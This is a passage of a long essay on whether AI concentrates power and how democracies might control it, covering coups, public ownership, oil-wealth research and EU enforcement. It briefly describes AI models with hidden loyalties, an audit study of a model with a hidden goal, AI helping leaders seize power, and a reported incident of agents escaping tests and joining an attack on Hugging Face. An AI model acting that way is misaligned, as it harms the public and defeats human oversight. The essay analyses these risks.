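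South Korea was an established democracy, and its laws worked because enough people refused to help President Yoon break them. Robots that obeyed him might have cleared the National Assembly before it voted to lift martial law. This supports the central claim in *AI-Enabled Coups*, but no army has yet replaced the soldiers it would need to occupy a capital. Robots would also depend on people for fuel, repairs and communications until machines could do that work too.

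A head of state would start with a large advantage over a chief executive. Soldiers are used to obeying the government, and many people would at first assume that a president's orders were legal. A chief executive has no such authority, and the state can cut the power to the company's data centres. Unless one developer gained an enormous lead, its chief executive would probably need allies inside the government. The more immediate danger is therefore an elected leader who uses AI to escape the next election, possibly with a company's help.

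### Would rival developers resist?

Rival companies would have good reason to resist a coup, because a dictator could seize their businesses too. If they had AI of similar quality, they could inspect one another's systems for hidden loyalties. But they may be less willing to help one another early on, when a coup would still be easy to prevent. OpenAI, for instance, quickly made its own agreement with the Pentagon when Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use of Claude.

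The companies also own parts of one another. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing price, and that Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that invested a further $26 billion when Anthropic listed. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon and Google's shares carry no general votes, so the two companies could not use them to vote out the people responsible for a serious problem at Anthropic. They could also lose a great deal of money if they exposed the problem.

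### Employees as a check

Staff have more direct power while a company still needs them to build its models. The clearest example is from OpenAI, where the charity's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

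OpenAI's employees had more power than its board, which had the legal right to choose the chief executive, and they used that power to protect him. Many probably believed the directors had made a mistake. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees can therefore stop a leader they distrust, but a popular leader can use their loyalty against the people meant to provide oversight.

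Google's employees won a concession from management in 2018, but it did not last. About 4,000 signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But in 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a contract with Israel, and in February 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons.

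The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026 shows that employees can still make their concerns public. It is weaker evidence that they can stop anything, since people who sign a letter and return to work are still building the next model. In November Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", but he left the company to decide what pace was safe. The letter would be a stronger check if company leaders expected its signatories to stop work if ignored.

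Anthropic's listing could make its employees more independent or less so. The Tech Portal reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, while most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Employees who have already sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign, but those still waiting to sell have good reason to avoid a scandal that would lower the price. In the longer run, if AI can do their research, threatening to resign will no longer give any of them leverage.

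### Gaining power without breaking the law

Those who control AI may not need a coup if the government depends on their systems. The Pentagon could drop Claude because other companies sold similar models. But if a country's tax offices, hospitals and courts all relied on one AI system that nobody could replace, its owner could demand favourable laws in exchange for keeping it running. Voters could remove the minister who signed the contract, but the next minister would still depend on the same supplier.

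Companies can also lobby for laws that protect their position. In 2025 large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July. In December President Trump gave the companies part of what they wanted by signing an executive order for the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the courts would decide whether those laws stand.

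Persuasion could be more powerful than either. As in the model in *Polarization by Design*, a controller who could change what voters wanted would not need to defy them. The best evidence on whether AI can persuade people that well comes from a study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities, who first published it in June 2026 and later added a follow-up from September.

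*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation in which an AI model or a human tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. In the first study, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

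The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Additional points for AI |
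|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human did better than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

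AI seems to have won mainly by providing more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

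The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people did as well as what they thought. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

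These effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the statements again, typically ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

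A single conversation with AI is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics permanently. But a campaign in the last week before an election would not need the effect to last, and a company whose assistant people use every day could repeat its message for years. The experiments may also overstate what AI could do in a real campaign, because the participants were paid volunteers who gave one persuader their full attention. Most voters would not spend 14 minutes reading political arguments, and those who did would also hear from the other side.

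If every campaign could use equally good AI, their efforts to persuade voters might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI could still gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed immediately because the answers were so strange, but they would be much less likely to notice a model that argued slightly better for one party than for the other.

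### Which safeguards have companies and governments adopted?

Forethought recommends rules against using AI for a coup, technical measures to enforce them, and wider access to information and decisions, so that no small group has an overwhelming advantage. Developers and governments have done some of this, often for other reasons.

| Proposed safeguard | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Train AI to refuse to help with a coup | Anthropic adopted such a rule for its general Claude models in January 2026 |
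| Let independent auditors search for hidden loyalties | Researchers have tested methods, but the US has no general requirement |
| Publish information about risks and protect whistleblowers | California has required some of this since January 2026 |
| Buy military AI from several developers | The Pentagon signed contracts with four in 2025, then excluded Anthropic in 2026 |
| Prevent one person from commanding enough military AI for a coup | A 2023 Pentagon directive requires human judgment over the use of force but sets no such limit |
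| Give several branches of government oversight of developers | The executive has a voluntary review period before release, with no formal role for Congress |

The most direct answer to the danger of a loyal AI workforce is a rule in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that describes how the model should behave. It tells Claude not to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such attempts have always needed. If the training works, Claude would refuse as the South Korean commander did. But Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, which does not cover every specialised model the company builds. Outsiders also cannot easily check which instructions the company's internal models follow.

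Audits could help detect hidden loyalties if auditors had enough access. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave four teams a model with a hidden goal and asked them to identify it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth had only the access of an ordinary customer and failed. An outside auditor with similarly limited access could therefore approve a model with a hidden loyalty.

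California's law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, which could make staff a stronger check on their company. But the law defines a catastrophe mainly by the number of deaths and injuries or the cost of the damage. An employee who discovered that a chief executive was quietly gaining control of government systems might not be protected until someone was likely to get hurt.

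A leader who wanted to seize power could remove many of these protections first. Forethought accepts this but thinks they would still help, because many potential plotters would act only if they saw an easy opportunity. It also argues that some protections, such as contract terms, are hard for one side to remove, because a government cannot change them without the developer's agreement. But a government that dislikes one developer's terms can buy from a competitor, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Contract terms would restrain a government only if every capable developer insisted on them, or if the legislature made them law.

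## Would AI owned by the state answer to the voters?

A legislature can tax and regulate a company it does not own, but it often learns of a decision only after the company has made it. Public owners could step in earlier. Senator Sanders has argued that voting shares and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Sanders and Schneier (2026) quote this passage in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, but disagree with the senator. An owner can also respond to dangers that existing law does not cover, while a regulator may have to wait for a new law. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* argues that executives who predict their products will destroy huge numbers of jobs can hardly complain if the public takes half of their companies.

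Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, support fully nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic only if the companies collapse financially. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses value within months, while competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes splitting each company in two if investors abandon them. The researchers would join a national laboratory supervised by Congress, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. The laboratory could train fewer models because it would not need to impress investors.

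Schneier and Sanders point out that Congress already oversees about $200 billion of research and development. But Anthropic alone has committed to spending roughly four times that on computing over the coming years. Bankruptcy might release the company from some of these contracts, but a laboratory that paid civil-service salaries, as Schneier and Sanders recommend, would struggle to keep its researchers. Such a collapse also looks less likely than it did in August, since investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion or more in November.

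### When the shareholder is also the regulator

Sanders and Schneier think public stakes in thriving AI companies would give the government the wrong incentives, though they do not reject such stakes outright. If Nvidia's value grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, a fund that owned half of it would gain $2.5 trillion. The fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible, and officials would have reason to relax regulations and protect the company from competitors. Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires are open to public stakes because they expect friendlier policies in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, also suspects that a fund might mainly protect the companies.

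Free-market critics worry more about the power that officials would gain. In *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that Washington would be the companies' customer, regulator and shareholder at once. The R Street Institute reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, warns that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". R Street itself fears that officials would use the government's stakes in AI companies to influence what AI models tell people.

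The Trump administration has already used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Congress had no vote on the decision. The plant's workers were probably grateful and may have seen it as democratic control, while a taxpayer or shareholder elsewhere might have called it favouritism.

Poland shows what can happen when a democratic government controls an important source of information. In January 2016 a new law let a minister appoint and dismiss the heads of public television, which soon became a mouthpiece for the governing party. The party still lost its majority in the October 2023 election. Two months later the new government replaced the broadcaster's management, using a method whose legality many lawyers disputed. Public ownership had helped the governing party, but voters could still remove it, partly because they could also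 watch private channels. Voters would have less protection if the state owned the only good source of news or the only good AI model.

Some on the left also have doubts about nationalisation. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* argues that neither company heads nor elected officials should decide alone how to use AI. It would start by asking whom AI affects and how deeply, and suggests that workers whose jobs are at risk may have the most at stake. Cecilia Rikap goes further and calls for international control, because people all over the world supplied the data. But AI affects almost everyone, so somebody would have to decide whose views count most. Elections are a crude way to decide this, but they at least give each adult one vote.

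### Did oil make governments less democratic?

A government that owns oil fields has income that does not depend on willing taxpayers, and a government that owned AI companies might be in the same position. Political scientists have spent more than twenty years studying whether oil wealth makes rulers less accountable.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's level of democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its fuel exports as a percentage of its economy. In simplified form, he found that

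Democracy = α − 0.035 × fuel exports five years earlier + other factors

The other factors included income, religion, membership of a group of mostly rich countries, and the country's democracy score five years earlier. A country such as Nigeria or Kuwait, with fuel exports equal to about 45% of its economy, would have a democracy score roughly 1.5 points lower because of its oil. A one-standard-deviation increase in oil exports, a typical difference between countries, went with a fall of about half a point.

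The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that began to export $10 billion of oil a year. If its average income had been $800, it would lose 0.93 points within five years, but if it had been $8,000, it would lose 0.16. Large discoveries seemed to do no harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross tested several explanations for why oil might help authoritarian rulers. Rulers can use oil money to keep taxes low so that people demand less in return, to pay supporters, and to spend more on the police and army. Oil can also make a country rich without the education and new kinds of work that tend to produce democratic movements. Farm exports did not reduce democracy, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings governments less money.

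However, countries with oil might have been less democratic for reasons Ross had not measured. When he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he acknowledged in a footnote.

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this comparison with data going back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, and found signs of harm to democracy in only eight. In 19 countries, democracy and resource wealth tended to rise together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. They also found no harm from oil when they used a statistical model of 163 countries. They concluded that the "resource curse" on democracy did not exist.

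Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the late 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies had kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. During the 1970s, governments seized the companies' local operations or imposed new contracts. According to one study that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

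The chance that a country would become democratic in a given year changed as follows:

| Period | Under $100 of oil per person | $100 or more | $500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship with little oil would have about a 56% chance of becoming democratic within 22 years. The chance would be 29% with at least $100 of oil per person, and 15% with at least $500. Oil producers as a group became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed much faster. Haber and Menaldo saw no harm partly because they had mostly compared each oil producer with its own past.

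Andersen and Ross also found the harm after 1980 in models that controlled for permanent differences between countries. Its estimated size depends heavily on where they split the data. An increase of one standard deviation in oil income, about $2,600 per person, is associated with a five-year fall on a 100-point democracy scale of one point if the split is at 1980 and 4.7 points if it is at 1984.

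Andersen and Ross believe that government control of the profits explains the change, but say they cannot prove it. Oil prices also soared in the 1970s, and Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin found that governments with weak institutions were more likely to seize oil companies in the first place. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross report the reverse effect when oil runs down, which at least fits the theory.

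These findings are mostly about how dictatorships survive, not how democracies collapse. Andersen and Ross cite research showing that oil income helps authoritarian governments stay in power but on average has no effect on democratic ones. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada stayed democratic through their resource booms, and that oil may have helped sustain democracy in Venezuela for decades. The evidence therefore gives little reason to think that owning AI companies would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship, but more reason to fear that AI income would help a government that had already stopped answering to voters stay in power.

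Private ownership of the companies would not remove this danger. A government that taxed away 98% of their profits would depend on its citizens just as little as one that owned the companies. The Sanders fund, however, would be too small to end the American government's dependence on taxpayers. It could pay out at most $350 billion a year, about 7% of what the government collected in 2025. To match that revenue with payouts of 5% a year, the fund would need $104 trillion, about 15 times its estimated size.

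### How Norway and Alaska kept control of their oil money

Norway's elected politicians were able to reduce the power of an oil company that the state owned outright. Before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, the country already had independent courts, competing political parties and capable officials. It had adopted a constitution in 1814 and given all adults the vote in 1913. In 1972 its parliament created the state oil company, Statoil, and a separate agency to regulate the industry. By the early 1980s Statoil expected to earn so much that politicians feared it would become too powerful. From 1985 the state therefore took over a large part of Statoil's share of the oil fields, and the income went straight to the treasury.

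Norway set up its oil fund in 1990. According to Zuckerman, it now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each Norwegian. The fund invests only abroad and may hold at most 10% of the voting shares in any company. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule to spend, on average, only the fund's expected return after inflation, currently 3% a year, which would be about $11,700 per person. Parliament approves the spending in the annual budget. Norwegians still pay high taxes, so their government depends on their willingness to pay them as well as on oil money.

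Under these rules, the public gains wealth from companies without controlling them. In November 2025 the fund, which owned about 1% of Tesla, voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but the package passed with more than 75% of the vote. The fund is therefore a good model for sharing AI's profits but a poor one for controlling AI companies.

Even a small shareholder can become reluctant to upset the companies whose shares it owns. Sanders and Schneier argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. In the same month as the Tesla vote, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules for selling shares. The government had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large technology companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. An elected parliament made this decision openly, but partly to protect the fund's returns.

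Alaska also had democratic institutions before it had much oil money. It became a US state in 1959, nine years before the discovery of its largest oil field, so the federal constitution already limited its leaders. In 1969 the state sold drilling rights for $900 million, and many Alaskans thought politicians wasted the money. In 1976 they approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings but not its capital.

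The fund began paying yearly dividends in 1982, and voters have strongly defended them. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83% voted no. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising much larger payments, but legislators have usually paid less than the old formula required.

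Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's fund, which has survived, but only ordinary law protects the dividend, and politicians have cut it even though voters care about it. The payments in the Sanders bill would be more like the dividend, because Congress would have to approve them every year, and public anger might deter cuts but could not force Congress to pay.

### One national project or several competitors?

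Public ownership could also mean a single national project to build AGI. This would leave fewer people able to challenge the government than if the state held shares in several companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good.

If American developers merged, they could stop racing one another and combine their computers. If this increased their lead over China, they could slow down when AI became most dangerous without falling behind. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a government that had created a national project to win the race would find it politically hard to pause. A single project might also protect its model weights better against theft, though foreign spies would try harder to steal them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*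 warns that a project with too little caution and security could damage national security.

Forethought thinks that a single project would concentrate power in three ways:

- No other Western developer would have the skill and the motive to expose hidden loyalties or other misconduct.
- The project would have less reason to sell its best AI, so everyone else would have weaker tools.
- It would work more closely with the government, because a president has only so much time and can pay more attention to one project than to five.

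A law could require a national project to share its technology and accept outside inspection. Competing companies already do some of this to avoid losing customers. The national project would do it only while the law was in force, and the people running the project might be able to change or ignore the law. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, if progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happened next, and that the project would choose whether to hand power back.

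Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports both sides of this argument. Competition let the military turn to another supplier, but it also meant the public heard about the dispute, because an independent company could refuse openly and go to court. An official in a secret national project could also have refused, but might have gone to prison for telling anyone why.

Having several developers could also make it harder to agree on high safety standards. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, accepts this. Forethought hopes that regulation could solve the problem, for example by requiring developers to get a central body's approval before training much more capable models. That body would have great power over the industry, but it would not own or run the AI.

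Forethought thinks a well-designed national project could be better than badly regulated competition. In one design, the project would do only the initial training and safety tests. Private companies would then adapt models almost as good as the project's best, and compete to sell them. Officials would still control the most powerful models but could not easily keep all the benefits for themselves. Forethought admits it has seen no convincing plan to stop such a project from breaking its own rules once it became powerful enough.

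### Who appoints, votes, inspects and dismisses?

Supporters of public control have suggested several designs, which would give voters very different powers.

| Design | Who appoints its leaders | Who votes the public's shares | Who can see inside the developer | Who can dismiss the developer's head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting fund | Government or legislature | Nobody | Nobody on the public's behalf | The existing board |
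| Commission with votes | President and Senate | The commission | Directors the commission elects | The board, if those directors have a majority |
| Publicly built model | A public university or agency | There are no shares | Anyone, if the developer publishes its data and methods | The university or agency |
| Citizens' assembly | A lottery chooses the members | Nobody, unless a law says otherwise | The members, if a law gives them access | Nobody, unless a law says otherwise |

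A non-voting fund would share the wealth and would stop a president from steering AI companies through the public's shares. But it would leave the people who control the companies today in charge. The government would also still profit when AI shares rose, which would give it a reason to regulate the companies gently. That incentive would be weaker if the fund owned shares in thousands of businesses, as Norway's does, rather than only in AI companies, because it would then lose money elsewhere if AI companies harmed other firms.

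A commission with votes could do much more for both the public and whichever party controlled it. Commissioners who could see a developer's plans might stop a dangerous release, but they could also arrange for its models to favour the government. The Sanders bill includes fixed terms and published votes, which would make such favouritism harder to arrange quickly and secretly. However, a party that held power for several years would still choose most of the commissioners, and newly elected leaders would have to wait for those commissioners' terms to end before replacing them.

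A publicly built model would avoid the problem of controlling a private company. Sanders and Schneier call this a "public option", a government service that competes with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss researchers built at public universities using a public supercomputer and properly licensed data. They admit that it does not seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is far more transparent. They would also tax AI companies, perhaps on their energy use.

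A public model good enough to keep essential services running would let a ministry or hospital refuse a private supplier's demands, even if private models were better. But voters would have to pay for the public model every year as private models improved, and it would not stop a private developer from building something dangerous. A government could also abuse a public model, although this would be harder if outsiders could inspect the model and run their own copies.

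Citizens' assemblies come closest to what Jacobin calls for, because they bring ordinary people into the decision. Organisers choose members by lottery, so the members roughly resemble the population, and companies and parties cannot know in advance whom to lobby. Members get time to hear experts and debate. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017. The government held a referendum the following year, and 66% of voters approved the change.

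A citizens' assembly has little power if politicians can ignore it. In 2019 France convened 150 citizens to propose climate policies, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". The government weakened or dropped many of them, and the members later gave its response an average of 3.3 out of 10. AI companies have also consulted the public on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit group asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the answers, though it was free to ignore them.

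A law could give an assembly a specific job that officials could not easily take over. For example, members chosen by lottery, rather than the congressional leaders who would write the lists under the Sanders bill, could select the commissioners who vote the public's shares. The law could also let the members question a developer's executives and dismiss a commissioner who hid a serious danger. Neither a chief executive nor a president could then fill the commission with allies, though a new majority in Congress could still repeal the law.

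## What can democracies do that host no leading AI developer?

A German law nationalising Anthropic would have very little effect. The state could take over the company's German offices and perhaps collect what German customers owe it. But the founders' Class F share, most of the researchers and the model weights would remain outside its reach, and American courts would almost certainly refuse to enforce the law. Nearly every other democracy is in the same position. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it, and its researchers could move to California.

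India alone has nearly a billion registered voters, about four times as many as the United States. Indian voters cannot vote for the Congress or the president whose laws and orders bind the leading developers. Even if American democracy worked perfectly, control of AI could still be unresponsive to them, because the president would have no electoral reason to follow Indian opinion.

### The order against foreign users

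On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using that model and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order followed Amazon's warning about Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not easily separate users of a shared cloud service by nationality.

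Americans lost access too, but they could complain to politicians with power over the officials responsible. Foreign governments could do little more than comment. A spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said that such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said such a loss of access could happen when people depended too much on particular models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *UE sobre veto de EUA a estrangeiros em IA*.

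Selected companies and government agencies regained access first, according to *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*. The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic promised to address security risks and work with officials on standards for future models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners the administration approved. A foreign hospital or ministry that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would have faced the same problem.

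### What the European Union can demand

The EU has about 450 million people, and AI companies want to sell to them. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model there, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies. It can:

1. demand documents and other information;
2. evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts, with access that may include source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92*;
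3. ask a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of a model or withdraw it from the European market, under the European Commission's *Article 93*;
4. impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, which Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes as part of the new enforcement regime.

The fine is capped at the higher of the two amounts, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a large developer, that is 3% of turnover, or about eleven days' sales. A company that expected to lose more by delaying a model might choose to pay the fine, so losing the European market is probably the stronger threat.

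So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety tests and the monitoring of models already on sale. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

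In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests. In the best-known case, about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues' test of control starts with whether anyone can detect a problem in time, which the Commission could not reliably do here.

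*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to support the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also want the EU to check companies' claims independently, because the most demanding rules rely on what developers declare about themselves.

Even a complete withdrawal would only stop a company from offering its model in Europe. The company could keep training it in the United States and selling it elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so a ban on selling them to Europeans might not have prevented the attack. A withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that used the model, and they would complain to the politicians who had supported the withdrawal.

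These democracies can more easily ban a particular use of AI. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can also enforce the ban directly in court. Europeans' elected legislators have banned this use without cutting off access to the general models.

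However, the American government can retaliate against enforcement. In December 2025 it denied visas to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners, accusing them of making American social media platforms censor opinions. Germany's foreign minister replied that the EU's platform law was democratically adopted and had no force outside the EU, according to Dawn's *Uproar in EU over US sanctions against anti-hate campaigners*. Officials deciding whether to withdraw an American AI model would have to expect similar retaliation, although that dispute was not about AI.

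### India's Sarvam and France's Mistral

A government can buy shares in domestic AI developers. India is considering this with Sarvam, a company founded in 2023 that builds models for Indian languages. The government has allocated it 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*, and subsidises their use. Raj's *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions* reports that the state might receive 1–2% of the company in return, through securities that convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* gives a valuation of $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15–30 million. One of Sarvam's founders said the company was open to government ownership, according to Das's *Sarvam open to govt owning stake in frontier model firms*.

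Such a small stake would give the government little say. It has more influence through the chips, because it can stop subsidising them. But the company's researchers could leave, as the Indian technology entrepreneur Harish Mehta warned in Hindustan Times.

In November 2026 Sarvam announced that it would also run open-weight models from other developers, including several from China, for its customers. Anyone can download these models. Critics objected because public money had supported Sarvam's chips. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, consider the objection legitimate but mostly criticise the government. It committed about 83% of its computing subsidies to companies building large models and 0.8% to researchers, students and fellows. Running downloaded foreign models has one advantage for India, because nobody abroad can switch them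 off, but open-weight models trail the best models.

The French state owns part of Mistral, the best-known European developer, through its investment bank, Bpifrance. Bpifrance took part in a September 2025 funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, became the largest shareholder with about 11%. The French parliament could probably nationalise Mistral much as it nationalised banks in 1982. At the 2025 valuation, compensation would be about a hundredth of what Anthropic's existing shares were worth on their first day of trading.

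Mistral is affordable to nationalise partly because it is not a leading developer. Jonas Geiping, a German AI researcher quoted by The Decoder, says it has "fallen far behind" over the past two years. France could make Mistral obey French voters, but this would not give them control over the American models that many French people would still use.

### Public computers and foreign data centres

European governments are also paying for computers. The EU is funding "AI factories", which are computing centres for researchers and companies, and larger "gigafactories", as Kalash mentions. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in the German town of Jülich, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. By comparison, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimated that the largest possible training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of chips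 of the kind Sarvam uses, and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Nvidia is American, so the US government could restrict future deliveries.

European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to catch up. After the June order, Gitta Kutyniok called for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint European investment like that behind the aircraft maker. Paul Röttger thinks Europe cannot compete with the best American models and should secure access through contracts, linked to data centre investments and backed by trade threats. But a contract with a developer cannot stop the US government from ordering a shutdown, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered. An agreement with Washington itself would give more protection, though a later president might withdraw from it.

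Democracies could also gain leverage by hosting data centres. Abu Dhabi, which is not a democracy, has gone furthest. Gulf News reports that Stargate UAE, OpenAI's first large data centre campus outside the United States, is under construction there. A host government controls permits and can cut the electricity, which would matter a great deal if the developer could not quickly move the work elsewhere. Taking over the models would be harder, because the developer could encrypt any copies of the weights on the servers or delete them remotely, and would not supply new versions.

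A data centre on national soil is not beyond American law either. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law* reports growing concern about this power. The June order also applied to foreign users wherever they were, so moving Fable 5 to a server in Frankfurt would not have given Germans access.

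A Dutch case shows what can go wrong when a government takes control of only part of a business. In September 2025 the economy minister gave himself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because he feared it would move technology and production to China. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finished most of its chips, and European carmakers began to run short of them. The minister suspended his order after seven weeks. A government that took over an American company's data centre could likewise find itself without the software that made the building useful.

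### What would Italy's state-run AI nationalise?

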